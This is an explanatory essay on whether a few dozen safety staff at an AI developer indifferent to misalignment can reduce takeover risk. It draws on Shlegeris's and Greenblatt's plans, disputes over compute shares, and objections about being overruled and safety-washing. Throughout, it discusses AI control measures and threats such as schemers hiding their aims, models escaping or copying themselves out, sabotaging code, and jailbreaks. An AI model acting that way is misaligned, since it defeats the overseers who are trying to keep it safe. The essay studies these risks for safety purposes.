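# Can a few dozen safety staff change outcomes at an AI developer that does not share their concern?

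## The scenario: a small safety team at a company that does not share its concern

AI safety is the field of research and engineering that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Some of this work happens inside the companies that build the most capable systems. Safety staff at these companies are employees whose main aim is to reduce catastrophic risk from the company's AI. They study how the systems behave and build safeguards around them. One of their central worries is misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. If misaligned systems became capable enough, they might seize lasting control from humans. Takeover risk is the probability that this happens.

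Some plans for lowering takeover risk assume a cooperative company. *What's the short timeline plan?*, an essay by a researcher at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, assumes that company leaders are "trustworthy enough" to put their first research-grade AI to work on safety. Other plans assume an unconcerned developer, whose leaders may talk about AI risk but will give up almost nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Perhaps ten people, or perhaps a few dozen, at such a company work on reducing that risk anyway. Whether they can achieve anything affects where safety researchers should take jobs and when they should leave them.

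### Ten people at a company in a hurry

Buck Shlegeris set out the scenario in *Ten people on the inside*, a January 2025 post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research. He works at Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned.

The post begins by describing four regimes of caution. In the "safety case" regime, developers take strong enough precautions that the overall risk from AI would be minimal if every developer did the same. Shlegeris takes this to mean a chance below 1% that a company's AIs escape its control in the first year of deployment (and below 5% if a model tries fairly hard to defeat the safeguards). In the "rushed reasonable developer" regime, the company means well but is in too much of a hurry to apply safeguards carefully. In the "rushed unreasonable developer" regime, the company is incompetent at safety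 measures and unwilling to put much effort into them. In the "existential war" regime, the developer is fighting for survival against a hostile nation or against AIs. It accepts far more risk because it regards defeat as no better than an AI takeover.

The ten people work for a rushed, unreasonable developer and are deeply worried about catastrophe from misalignment. Their company pays lip service to AI risk, broadly defined, and sometimes talks about the dangers of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work a human can). It does not take misalignment very seriously, and perhaps takes least seriously the possibility of schemers, AI systems that hide their real aims while working towards them.

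*Ten people on the inside* describes a company that resembles a start-up, where whoever takes on a task largely decides how to do it. This gives the ten safety staff a fair amount of freedom. But they have very little political capital, and they keep their jobs because firing them would be more trouble than letting them carry on. Their safeguards therefore have to use little compute, the computing power for training, running and studying AI systems. They also have to be very easy for everyone else to live with, because colleagues will roll back anything that makes their own work harder. A technique can still be complicated if only the team has to deal with the complication.

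Shlegeris sometimes imagines the safety team getting 3% of the company's compute. The person who persuaded him to go that high explained in a reply to his post that ten people among about a thousand researchers make up 1% of the staff, and that some of what they want to do would look so obviously reasonable that they could get rather more than that share. Another commenter, drawing on experience at Google, also started at 1% but lowered the estimate to perhaps 0.3%, because a safety team doesn't use much compute and its work is, by assumption, less useful to the company than other researchers' work. These figures are guesses that differ by a factor of ten, but the second commenter said 0.3% would still be enough for useful safety research, so the scenario doesn't depend on which is right.

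The team's success may depend more on who the ten are. One reply said that ten safety researchers picked at random would probably not accomplish much, while a carefully selected ten might. The defender of the 3% figure agreed that at least some of the ten would need hustle and political savvy, which he thought unusual in the field.

### One irresponsible leader or several irresponsible equals

Shlegeris thinks this kind of situation is "scarily plausible". If powerful AI arrives soon, he expects at least some of the competing companies to have no more political will than this one. Political will here means a company's or government's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He also worries that planners spend too much effort on the more hopeful case where a responsible developer has a substantial lead. He bases these views on judgements about competition and haste, and gives no data for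 them in the post.

The scenario has two versions. In the first, one careless company is clearly ahead in capabilities (what an AI system can do, safely or not). Shlegeris calls this "pretty plausible". In the second, many companies deploy powerful AI at about the same time and some of them are careless, which he considers very likely.

The second version requires less bad luck, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are five such companies, each with an independent 30% chance of being this careless. The chance that all five are careful is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one is careless is about 83%. Real companies face the same competitive pressures and tend to be careless or careful together, which would lower the 83%, but not below 30%.

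The two versions call for different work. Where one irresponsible company leads, its systems are the most likely to cause a catastrophe first, and Shlegeris suggests that responsible companies behind it should perhaps prioritize safety research the leader can import over reducing the risks of their own AI. Where several companies are level, he thinks insiders at the careless one should focus on stopping it from causing a disaster, and not use their access to its AI to produce research for the world at large, since people at other companies can do that. It may be hard to know which version applies. A commenter pointed out that companies keep some information about capabilities private, so a company that has fallen far behind may not know it.

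### Plans A to E

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, helped develop many of the ideas in Shlegeris's post. In October of the same year, his *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) arranged five possible responses to misalignment, one more than the title lists, by the political will each requires.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | What that makes available for safety |
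|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, in strong international cooperation | Ten years of extensive safety investment and slow, controlled AI progress |
| B | The US government | One to three years of lead time |
| C | A leading AI company | The company's own lead of two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside a company with minimal buy-in | A limited amount of compute |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing, so the work is to increase political will |

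Shlegeris's ten people belong in Plan D, in which the team tries to extract research and prepare for a handoff that is at least plausibly safe. A handoff is the point at which humans leave further AI development, including safety work, to AI systems. Greenblatt estimates that takeover risk rises with each plan, from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. He concludes that effort should go mainly into Plans C and D, where much depends on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

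*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of later working notes by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, gives the clearest distinction between Plan C and Plan D. In their Plan C, the company's leadership is willing to make large sacrifices to reduce takeover risk, such as slowing down for several months. In Plan D, the company may keep training more capable systems and "there's nothing the safety team can do about it", so the team has to fit its research around a schedule that other people set.

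The letters have since acquired a second meaning. In *AI 2040*, a policy scenario that Larsen, Greenblatt and four co-authors published in July 2026, Plans A to D are courses that the United States might take. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists Plan D as "Race to ASI" (artificial superintelligence). Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) reports that this race leaves at least 1% of resources for safety and that five of the six authors put the chance of it happening at 25% to 50%, the highest range for any of the plans. That range is not the probability of Shlegeris's scenario, because a country can race while one of its companies keeps a large and influential safety staff, and a careless company can exist in a country that is not racing. From here on, the letters have their 2025 meaning.

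### Which companies count as unconcerned

One way to measure a company's concern is by the delay it would accept, since companies that differ widely on this could publish the same statement about taking AI risk seriously. The leader in Greenblatt and Larsen's Plan C would give up several months, but even that leader leans towards pressing ahead and would run a large risk of takeover for a better chance of winning. The Apollo researcher's essay describes a company that fully expects to build AGI by 2027 and promises to carry out a safety plan if the delay is no more than three months. The company in Shlegeris's scenario would accept almost no delay.

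Concern also varies with the kind of danger. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) separates catastrophic misuse, in which people use AI for cyberattacks or for biological and other weapons, from loss of control to misaligned AI. A company might prepare thoroughly for the first and hardly at all for the second, and it would still be unconcerned by the ten people's standard.

The same essay gives Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as examples of developers whose published policies consider catastrophic misuse. Most of the public evidence about safety teams comes from companies like these, which say they are concerned, because they have hired a number of safety staff who have written and argued about their employers in public. There is much less evidence about companies that never hired such people. The companies that say they are concerned also differ from one another.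 In a reply under his own post, Shlegeris set Anthropic apart because he expects many people there to try to implement reasonable safety techniques, so one more person doing so would add much less.

Evidence from these companies therefore applies only indirectly to Shlegeris's scenario. If leaders who professed concern overruled their safety staff, leaders without that concern would presumably do so at least as readily. A success is harder to generalize from, because it may have depended on sympathetic leaders.

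### What a team could change

A team's value is its marginal risk reduction, which is how much lower the probability of catastrophe is with the team than without it. A pool's first lifeguard reduces the risk of drowning far more than a sixth would, however good the sixth is. If the chance of catastrophe were 20% without the team and 19% with it, the team would reduce the risk by one percentage point. Nobody can observe both numbers, since a company either has the team or does not, so any estimate of the difference depends on a model or on somebody's judgement.

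The same comparison depends on replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the work if a given person did not. If a bus driver calls in sick, the passengers arrive as usual when an equally good colleague takes the route, but the bus doesn't run if there is no colleague. For safety staff, the likely substitute matters as much as their own skill. At an unconcerned developer, that substitute might be an equally committed researcher, someone who cares much less, or nobody.

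The ten could change the outcome most directly by preventing a catastrophe. A safeguard they install might stop an AI from escaping, or their alignment research might produce a model that people could more safely rely on.

Delay is a weaker result, valuable only if someone uses the time. It also looks like the hardest result for this team to get, because its company will give up almost nothing for safety and may keep training regardless of the team's advice.

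The other two routes depend on people outside the team. The ten could produce concrete evidence of risk, for instance by catching a model deceiving its developers, and this might persuade their own leaders, a rival company or a government to act. They could also share research or use other people's. Shlegeris expects far more people with these worries to be outside the company than inside it, and he wants the outsiders to prepare techniques that ten people with a small budget could adopt. A team might achieve a good deal by either route without making its own employer's systems any safer, and counting the safeguards installed there would capture little of that.

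A safety team can also make outcomes worse, through safety-washing or acceleration. Safety-washing means using safety staff, research or promises to make a company look safer than it is. *Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023) compares it to greenwashing. Acceleration means causing dangerously capable systems to exist earlier. A team's work can make the development process safer but also faster, and if the resulting systems are dangerous, people are exposed to them sooner.

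There are three objections to relying on a small team. The first is that leaders who do not share the team's concern can overrule it, deny it compute and information, or get rid of it, as several replies to Shlegeris warned. The second is that the team makes the company look safer than it is. One reader of *Beware safety washing* argued along these lines that safety teams at the big AI companies had "far too placated" the people most alarmed about AI. The third is that safety work can make AI systems more capable in general and so speed up the arrival of dangerous ones. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* acknowledges this side effect for a "decent fraction" of the improvements that would make AI better at safety work.

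## The case that a small team is worth having

Shlegeris concludes in *Ten people on the inside* that "ten is much better than zero". He thinks ten thoughtful employees could substantially reduce the risk from a company that cares little about misalignment. He would like every major AI developer to have at least a few people who work hard on the problem with a minimal budget.

### Why a careless company might put up with the team

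The argument claims that some useful safety measures need very few resources. In a company as loosely managed as this one, the team can install them without convincing the leaders that AI is dangerous, and the leaders will keep the team as long as tolerating it is easier than firing it. If all of this is true, the ten can reduce some of the risk even if the leaders never agree with them.

An office manager who doesn't care about recycling probably won't buy bins for it. But if an employee sets some out, the manager has little reason to remove them, and even less reason to fire anybody, until the bins block the corridor.

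Some cheap and useful measures happen very late or never unless a safety team takes them on, even though no one at the company would mind them and some people would welcome them. Neel Nanda, who leads a safety research team at Google DeepMind, explained why in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. He said that companies generally have nobody whose whole job is to look for missed opportunities, least of all in safety, and that many machine learning researchers prefer to fix today's problems because future ones are hard to predict. He now thinks he was badly wrong to assume, as he once did, that somebody at the company was already working on any measure that made money and that nobody would allow one that didn't. If that were true, a safety team would have little to do.

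Nanda's experience comes from a company where respected senior researchers already press for safety, and he doesn't consider his colleagues negligent. His account is good evidence that useful work can go undone because everyone is busy, but it is weaker evidence about a company whose leaders would rather the work didn't happen.

### Low cost and little burden

Shlegeris's two conditions are that safeguards use little compute and place little burden on other teams. The first helps the ten avoid objections from the company's leaders, who control the compute budget. People disagree about how much of that budget the team could get. The second helps them avoid objections from colleagues, who can complain or undo the change. A form that every engineer had to fill in before training a model would use no compute but would annoy everyone. Having a second AI check all of the first one's work overnight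 might use too much compute, even if it annoyed nobody.

Shlegeris says thinking about the second condition made him more enthusiastic about research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from causing harm even if they are misaligned. Many control techniques, though not all, let a single team handle most of the complexity.

One commenter with experience at Google replied that there are "approximately zero" useful measures that make nobody's work harder. Even finding out what another team is doing means interrupting it. Another commenter agreed, and added that in a company where things only just work, anyone proposing a change has to offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking something.

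The first commenter later made an exception: the team could review the company's internal use of its AI after the fact, so that nobody had to wait for approval. The commenter thought this would cause some trouble but be manageable, especially if the review also produced analysis the company wanted anyway. Someone else suggested safeguards that also improve the product, for example by catching jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

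These replies weaken the second condition without removing it. A measure that causes some inconvenience can probably survive if the people affected get something in return. The ten therefore have fewer options than a reader of the original post might expect, and safeguards with an obvious commercial use have an advantage. A safeguard against an AI that hides its aims may have no such use until the AI does something alarming.

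### Evidence, safeguards and alignment research

Shlegeris gives the ten three kinds of work, and says they are basically the same three that a responsible developer would have.

Safety staff can gather concrete evidence of risk to increase political will. This helps only if the evidence persuades somebody, and one commenter warned that a very irresponsible developer might forbid publication or stop the research before it started. The same commenter added that the company's leaders might be sceptical of research done elsewhere, and couldn't say which consideration mattered more. The leaders would at least find evidence from their own models harder to dismiss as irrelevant to them.

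Safeguards, the main subject of Shlegeris's research, are meant to lower the chance that an AI escapes or causes some other serious problem. They can work even if the team persuades nobody, so they best suit a company that ignores the team's concerns.

The team can also do alignment research to produce a model that people can defer to as comfortably as possible. This matters if the company is going to hand important decisions to AI whatever the team thinks. Alignment research probably requires the most cooperation from the company, because a better-aligned model protects people only if the company uses it in place of the one it would otherwise have built.

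One reply suggested that if safeguards and alignment research prove too ambitious, the team could still look for ways to avert the worst failures, even if it doesn't expect things to go well overall.

### Why the first few people should matter most

The case for having ten safety staff at a careless company relies on diminishing returns. Each extra person adds less than the one before, because the first to arrive can pick the easiest and most valuable measures, and those who come later work on what is left.

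Suppose a company's systems have 100 dangerous faults and each safety researcher finds half of those that remain. The first researcher finds 50 and the second finds 25, but the fifth finds only about three. Losing one of two researchers would therefore raise the number of undetected faults from 25 to 50, while losing one of five would raise it from about three to about six.

This is why Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving a company that has very few safety staff, although he says it depends on their skills. In his experience, most people who left over a lack of caution did so because they found the job very unpleasant and expected their research to go better elsewhere. According to another reply, staying is viable for someone who can tolerate a fairly unpleasant workplace and will focus on putting safeguards in place or preparing to.

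This advice doesn't apply to Anthropic, because one more safety-minded person there would be like the fifth or fiftieth researcher in the example. Shlegeris still thinks a job there can make sense, particularly for someone who wants to do safety research that other companies can use.

Mark Xu applied similar reasoning to the whole field in *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*. He argued that Google DeepMind has the talent and computers to build the most capable models, so safety researchers should want it to have a strong safety department. They may favour Anthropic partly because they find its culture more pleasant to work in. Few people work on AI safety. Olson (2026) roughly estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

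However, returns don't necessarily diminish from the first person onwards. Someone replying to Xu asked whether safety at an AI company is more like Swiss cheese or an O-ring. In the Swiss cheese model, every safeguard has holes, but each extra one blocks some of the accidents that got through the others. In the O-ring model, a single failure can be enough to cause disaster, as when a faulty rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 although the rest of the shuttle was working. If an AI could escape through any of eight gaps, a team that closed seven of them might achieve very little, because a capable system could find the eighth.

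Another reply suggested that strong researchers become more productive when many work together, since they can learn from one another and criticize each other's ideas. Others pointed out that Anthropic is smaller and so perhaps easier to influence. They also guessed that it gives each safety researcher more compute, but none of the replies included measurements.

Each pattern could hold at a different team size. One person might achieve almost nothing, ten might cover the most important gaps, and the two-hundredth might again add little. Shlegeris compares ten people with none, so the claim can hold even if the first two or three are ineffective by themselves, but not if the smallest useful team is much larger than ten.

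### Help from outside the company

The ten don't have to invent everything they install, because people at other companies and independent organisations can prepare research for them to use.

This divides the work according to what each group has. The outsiders have more people and, before the dangerous period begins, more time. They can develop a technique, test it, and reduce the resources it needs until a small team could use it. The insiders have access to the company's systems and know which changes their colleagues would accept, so they can adapt the technique and put it in place. Shlegeris wants research on safeguards that need few resources to happen now, and says this is an important part of why Redwood works on control.

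Nanda described something similar within Google DeepMind. A few senior people there deal with the rest of the organisation, and most of the safety staff help them by showing that a technique works, making it cheaper, or checking it for side effects. Decision makers find it much easier to accept code that somebody has already written. Outsiders could do much of this work too, but they couldn't easily fit the code to systems they have never seen.

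There is some evidence that safety practices spread between companies. In 2023, Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, which set out the precautions it would take as its models became more capable. According to 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), the policy seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to create similar ones over the following year. However, a policy document is easier to copy than a working safeguard. Those companies had also already expressed concern about catastrophic risk, so a small team at an unconcerned developer would have a harder job.

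### Useful roles at harmful companies

80,000 Hours thinks a person whose job directly addresses the problems that make AI dangerous can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it. Such jobs include alignment research, designing rules for releasing new systems safely, and preventing the theft of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy). This argument doesn't require the company to be loosely managed.

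A safety team can be useful even at a developer that does more harm than good. A chemical plant may also do more harm than good to the town around it, but as long as the plant is running, the town is better off if it has a safety engineer, who may prevent an explosion.

80,000 Hours also gives reasons why safety work may go better inside an AI company than outside one. Safety researchers there may have stronger models, more compute, better equipment for experiments, more information and stronger collaborators. People who design safety procedures can talk to those who will have to follow them. The jobs are also hard to fill because they require a lot of skill and a thorough understanding of the risks.

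Some of these advantages shrink at an unconcerned developer. A team of ten has few colleagues to work with, and its compute budget may be smaller than that of a safety group at a more sympathetic company. But it still has access to the company's own models and can see how people there use them, and outsiders may have no substitute for either.

80,000 Hours is also more cautious than Shlegeris about where to work. It says that, as a rule of thumb, people who want to reduce catastrophic risk do much better at a company that acknowledges the risk and has teams working on it. It thinks protecting powerful systems from theft is probably beneficial however irresponsible the company is, but that working in the company's communications department is not. It advises against taking a job mainly in the hope of changing the company's culture or decisions. That advice fits the scenario of the ten well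 enough, since their plan relies on what they can build themselves.

80,000 Hours last substantially updated its review, *Should you work at a frontier AI company*, in August 2024. When it cross-posted the review to the Effective Altruism Forum, it explained that events since the first version had made it more concerned about these companies, but that it still thought some people should work at them. Its overall verdict was "it's complicated".

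Nanda gave the argument conditional support in 2025, when he told Wiblin that he wants every company at the frontier to have an excellent safety team, whatever its leaders think. But he expects only certain kinds of people to have a big impact at companies less interested in safety, and many others to have very little. The right person, in his view, can get things done in an organisation, makes their own opportunities, can work calmly with people they disagree with on important questions, and thinks independently. Nanda finds it hard to hold a very different view from the people around him, and he advises anyone who finds it at least as hard not to join such a company.

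Joe Carlsmith, who wrote about his reasons for joining Anthropic in late 2025, thinks the company is probably good for the world but is less sure than he would like to be. He doesn't treat that question as decisive, as long as his own work there does good. He thinks several safety-focused people he knows are right to work at institutions he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful overall. He also takes seriously the worry that safety talent would be more useful if it were less concentrated at Anthropic, but he joined because a particular job there suited him.

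Nanda already worked at an AI company, and Carlsmith was about to start at one. Their views are informed, but having chosen this work gave both a reason to think well of it. Shlegeris works outside the companies, so he has less of a personal stake in the answer but also less direct experience of the job.

### What has to be true

The case depends on several premises, most of which are claims about how AI systems and companies actually behave.

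| Premise | Kind of claim | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Some cheap, unobtrusive measures noticeably reduce risk | Empirical | Trials on models that researchers have made misbehave on purpose, with a record of costs and complaints |
| Staff can install them without the leaders' active support | Empirical, and likely to vary between companies | Accounts from current and former employees |
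| Tolerating the team is easier than firing it | Empirical | The history of safety teams that became inconvenient |
| Ten suitable people will take the jobs and stay | Empirical | Hiring and turnover at companies with little interest in safety |
| Nobody else would do the work as well | Empirical, but about a situation that nobody can observe | What happened to similar work when safety staff left |
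| The company could build systems dangerous enough for this to matter | A forecast | Its progress compared with its competitors' |
| The team does more good than any false reassurance or acceleration it causes | Partly empirical | Changes in outside pressure, and in the pace of development |
| Working for a company that does harm overall can be acceptable | Moral | Argument |

The first premise has some support, because even the commenter who began by saying there were "approximately zero" useful measures came up with one. That doesn't show how much risk such measures remove. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic said in a different interview with Wiblin that people with almost any skills can now probably help AI go well. That makes it more likely that ten people could find something useful to do, but he wasn't talking about employees with no budget and no allies.

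The premise that nobody else would do the work as well is easy to underrate because a company has commercial reasons to fix some safety problems, such as a product that ignores customers' instructions. But Nanda argues that a company which waits for a problem to hurt the product will then fix it in a hurry, and the standard fix is to train the model on more examples of good behaviour. This often works, but he doesn't think it would work for a model that deceives people, and better tools take time to develop. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* adds that staff who don't care about existential safety may pursue whatever looks good on the available measures. They would then help the company hide its problems without fixing them, which could leave it with deceptive AIs.

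Only the last premise in the table is purely moral. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some people think it is never right to contribute to faster AI progress while nobody has a plan to make it safe. Better evidence about what the team prevents wouldn't settle the matter for someone who holds that view and thinks the team's work would speed up AI progress. Carlsmith thinks the people he knows at more harmful institutions are doing something right as well as useful, but grants that the ethics can get complicated.

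Even if every premise holds, that doesn't mean any particular person should join. The ten might greatly reduce the risk at one company when they could have done more good at another company, in a government or at a non-profit. A commenter on Shlegeris's post raised this comparison and said the answer depends on the people.

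## The objection that leaders can overrule, starve or dismiss the team

The ten employees in Shlegeris's scenario can install safeguards only while nobody senior chooses to stop them. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own opinion, wrote in a reply that Shlegeris "far overestimates" the influence and resources that safety staff would have at a rushed, unreasonable developer (*All of Zac Hatfield-Dodds's Comments + Replies*).

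A company can defeat a safety team by overruling it or by starving it of the compute, information or staff it needs to do its work. It can also replace members who leave or are dismissed with people who won't object.

Suppose a restaurant employs someone to check that its food is safe. The owner could serve fish she has rejected, refuse to buy her a thermometer, or replace her with someone who approves everything. To keep bad fish from being served, she would need both the means to find it and the power to throw it out, and neither would be much use to a successor who didn't care.

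The remedies for a safety team differ in the same way. If leaders overrule it, the team needs evidence strong enough to change their minds, or help from someone with power over them, such as a board or a regulator. One reply to *Ten people on the inside* suggested whistle-blowing and anonymous leaks, which would work well alongside concrete evidence of risk. A starved team needs methods that use fewer resources, finished tools from outside, or a share of compute that the company can't easily take back. A team at risk of being replaced needs protection from dismissal, or safeguards that keep working after it has gone. Awkward questions in meetings would probably stop when the team left, but engineers might keep using an automated check they had come to rely on.

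Safety doesn't always suffer when leaders overrule the team. A former OpenAI employee who joined the discussion said that it is really hard to know which safety policies a company should adopt now, and that many of the policies safety staff had pushed for, including some of this person's own, were mostly for show and useful chiefly as costly signals. They did want OpenAI to take a few concrete steps, above all to improve its security. A team with very little political capital would do better to spend it on steps like those.

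### Whether a useful safeguard can leave everyone else alone

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, claimed that "approximately zero" useful safeguards leave other people's work undisturbed. If he is right, almost every useful safeguard gives somebody a reason to complain, and the team's freedom to act without permission is worth much less than it seems.

Shah's explanation, in *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*, is that Shlegeris vastly underestimates the complexity and constraints of production systems, the ones that run a company's products. For example, a program that checks an AI's output for signs of trouble needs access to the output, somewhere to store it, and permission to read what may be customers' private data. Different people probably control each of these, and all of them have other work.

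Shah said he might change his mind about a company whose staff were free enough to ignore laws. Shlegeris asked which laws he meant, because he imagined the ten working mostly on internal deployments, where the company's own employees use the AI. He also thought Shah was relying too heavily on Google, whose production systems are more complicated than most. Shlegeris may be right about that, but Hatfield-Dodds, who works at a different company, agreed with Shah about the workflow problem. Both sides argued from experience of how such companies run and had no data.

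Shah's exception is monitoring that runs after the fact, which causes little disruption but is slow. A review the next morning could catch an AI that had been sabotaging code for a month, but it would come too late to stop one that copied itself out of the company in an hour.

Fabien Roger, another safety researcher, raised a related difficulty in an exchange with Shah about some kinds of alignment research. If a technique makes AI more useful and is easy to find, he suggested, companies will adopt it without any push from safety staff. If it doesn't make AI more useful, they won't adopt it even if safety staff push for it, because the evidence that it reduces risk is weak. Roger had low confidence in this argument and later said he had been at least somewhat wrong.

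Shah's reply was about MONA, a training method he helped to develop. MONA rewards an AI for each step based on whether an overseer approves of it, and doesn't reward earlier steps for later results. This is meant to give the AI less reason to pursue long plans that its overseers don't understand. Shah thinks companies could use MONA almost immediately, but he sees no point in it yet because it carries an "alignment tax", meaning that the developer has to accept worse performance or do more work to get better alignment.

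That could change without anyone noticing. Ordinary training might produce a coding AI that skips error checks to make its programs respond faster, and engineers might repair each fault separately without realizing that the training method caused them all. Even if they thought of MONA, their first attempt would probably go badly unless somebody had already learned how to give the approvals. So a technique can go unused even when it would improve the product. A small team could help by having a tested version ready when the company needs it, which is more realistic than persuading an unconcerned developer to accept MONA's drawbacks in advance.

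### The dispute over compute

Greenblatt argued that the team could get 3% of the company's compute, and Shah argued for 0.3%. Both started from the team's 1% share of the researchers.

For a company with 100,000 AI chips, the estimates work out as follows.

| Share of compute | What it assumes | Chips for each of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (Greenblatt) | Some of the team's projects look reasonable to people with different priorities, so it gets more than its headcount would suggest | 300 |
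| 1% (the starting point for both) | Compute follows headcount | 100 |
| 0.3% (Shah) | The team uses less compute than researchers who build more capable models, and the company values its work less | 30 |

Greenblatt had in mind projects such as monitoring how employees use the company's AI, training a model to give forecasts and advice, and using models to do safety research. A manager who didn't care about misalignment might still approve a better forecasting model.

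Shah reasoned that if the team's work were more useful to the company than other research, other researchers would already be doing it. This assumes that a company notices most of its good opportunities, but in Nanda's experience companies often miss them. Even so, a missed opportunity helps the team get compute only if the leaders recognize its value once somebody points it out, and leaders of a rushed company may not take the time to listen.

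Hatfield-Dodds objected to the size of the 3% figure. He suggested taking 3% of an AI company's estimated spending on compute. If the company spent $10 billion a year, the ten would receive $300 million, or $30 million each. He doubted that leaders in a hurry would divert that much money from work they cared about to people working on a topic they didn't.

He also thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised to its Superalignment team, a promise he said the company later withdrew. OpenAI had promised 20%, but only of the compute it had secured when it made the promise, and it was to provide that compute over four years. As a company grows, a fixed amount of compute becomes a smaller share of its total. If a company promised 20% of 10,000 chips and then grew to 100,000, its team would be entitled to 2,000 chips, or 2% of the new total.

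The headcount estimate has a similar problem, because Shlegeris's 3% is a share of the whole company's compute, while the 1% is the team's share of the researchers. If half the company's chips were serving customers, dividing the rest equally among researchers would give the team of ten 1% of that half, or 0.5% of the whole.

Only a real budget from a company of this kind could settle the dispute. Shah considers his lower figure enough for useful safety work, and it seems the safer one to plan for, because methods that fit within it would also work for a team with more.

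### Restricted information, hiring and secret projects

Another reply to *Ten people on the inside* listed three problems that might make even measures needing few resources hard for the team. Extra compute would not solve any of them.

The company might stop information from passing between its departments, which the commenter had heard already happens to some extent. The safety team then couldn't inspect risky projects itself and would have to find somebody on each one to do it. If there were twenty risky projects, the team would need twenty people willing to report on their own colleagues.

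Shah replied that this can happen without anyone deliberately restricting information. He said information flows badly by default in any fast-moving organisation of more than 1,000 people, and companies have to work hard just to keep the problem from getting worse. He was willing to bet that more Anthropic and OpenAI employees would agree with this than disagree, though he admitted he might be generalizing too much from Google. If he is right, the team can learn a good deal by asking around, although every question interrupts someone. If leaders are keeping secrets on purpose, asking around may only draw attention to the team.

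Staff can also lose the ability to tell whether their company is keeping its promises. *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* describes how this could happen with security at Anthropic. Employees who understand security can judge it fairly easily by asking how they would steal the model weights. If the company doesn't aim to protect the weights from its own employees, finding an easy way to steal them no longer shows that it has broken a promise. Staff then find it harder to judge the company's security and to complain that it falls short.

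The second reason on the list was hiring. After enough arguments, the company might decide that people who worry about misalignment cause constant problems and stop employing them. The team would then disappear without anyone being dismissed. If a quarter of the members left each year and nobody replaced them, about four of the ten would remain after three years. Each dispute might therefore mean fewer new members later, but a team that avoided every dispute would get little done.

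The last possibility was that a few trusted people inside the company might build superintelligence in secret, if AI could do most of the labour. The commenter thought leaders might choose this if they feared leaks or wanted to seize power. The ten could keep their jobs, their compute and their colleagues' goodwill while safeguarding systems that were no longer the company's most dangerous. They would need an ally in the secret group, or an outside authority able to find out what the company's chips were being used for. The commenter gave no probability for any of this, and it would require AI to replace far more of the company's staff than the other two possibilities would.

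### Who the ten people are

Shah doubts that ten safety researchers picked at random would accomplish much. If the ten were really well selected, he would raise his estimate of their share of compute from 0.3% to about 1%.

Shlegeris agreed that some of the ten would need political savvy, which takes time that researchers could spend on research. Shah has said that the safety team at Google DeepMind faces this choice when it decides how much effort to put into networking and building influence so that its safeguards reach production. He described the team as tending to seek "wizard power rather than king power", roughly the ability to do remarkable things personally rather than to get other people to do them. That preference suits a company where respected senior people already argue for safety. At an unconcerned developer, a team with the same preference could build an excellent safeguard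 that nobody would put into production.

Shah also asked why anyone should assume the ten would be well selected. People outside the company can encourage suitable candidates to apply, but the company decides whom to hire, and one that dislikes trouble may prefer those least likely to cause it. Some of the best hires may then leave because the job is unpleasant. Political skill is therefore something to recruit for, and a plan that assumes the team will have it is probably too optimistic.

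### A safeguard that costs two weeks

Suppose the ten want to test a new model for signs that it hides its aims, which would delay the launch by two weeks.

The team has to hear about the launch in time. If it learns the date only three days beforehand, customers may already be expecting the product, and leaders will find it almost impossible to grant a request that would have been inconvenient a month earlier.

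The team also needs compute. Suppose a test takes two weeks on 1,000 chips, which is 1% of the company's 100,000. If the work divides evenly among the chips, the test would take less than five days with 3% and nearly seven weeks with 0.3%. A team with less compute must therefore ask for a longer delay, which makes the company's leaders more likely to overrule it.

To test a model, the safety team needs the engineers who built it to hand over a finished version and stop changing it. The engineers might agree, then find a bug halfway through the tests and fix it, leaving the team with results for a model that the company no longer plans to release.

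The leaders can see how much a two-week delay would cost in lost sales, and they don't believe in the danger. Even if they agree to the delay, they can change their minds when a competitor announces a launch.

If the team wins anyway, the leaders may remember who delayed them. When two of the ten leave, the company might replace them with people who think a two-day test is enough. The next model would still get a safety test, but a much weaker one.

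If the team had an independent 80% chance of getting past each of these five obstacles, it would get past all of them only about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80% is invented, but a plan that needs everyone's cooperation can easily fail even when each person is fairly likely to cooperate.

The team could improve its chances by asking for less. It could start testing an earlier version of the model before anyone set a launch date, and share any jailbreaks it found with the product team. It could then let the launch go ahead and review the model's activity afterwards. One reply to *Ten people on the inside* similarly favoured weaker but less demanding safeguards, because a technique helps only if the company deploys it in time.

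With no delay to approve and little for the engineers to do, three of the five obstacles would remain, and the same invented odds would give the team about an even chance (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). But the company would release the model before anyone had finished checking whether it hid its aims, and the review might reveal hidden aims too late.

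## The objection that the team makes the company look safer than it is

People outside an unconcerned developer might hear that it has a safety team, assume that somebody is dealing with the danger, and do less about it themselves. If the ten safety staff can't reduce the danger, having them could then be worse than having no team. Similarly, a hotel guest who sees a smoke alarm may not bother to find the fire exit, so she would be safer with no alarm than with one that has no battery.

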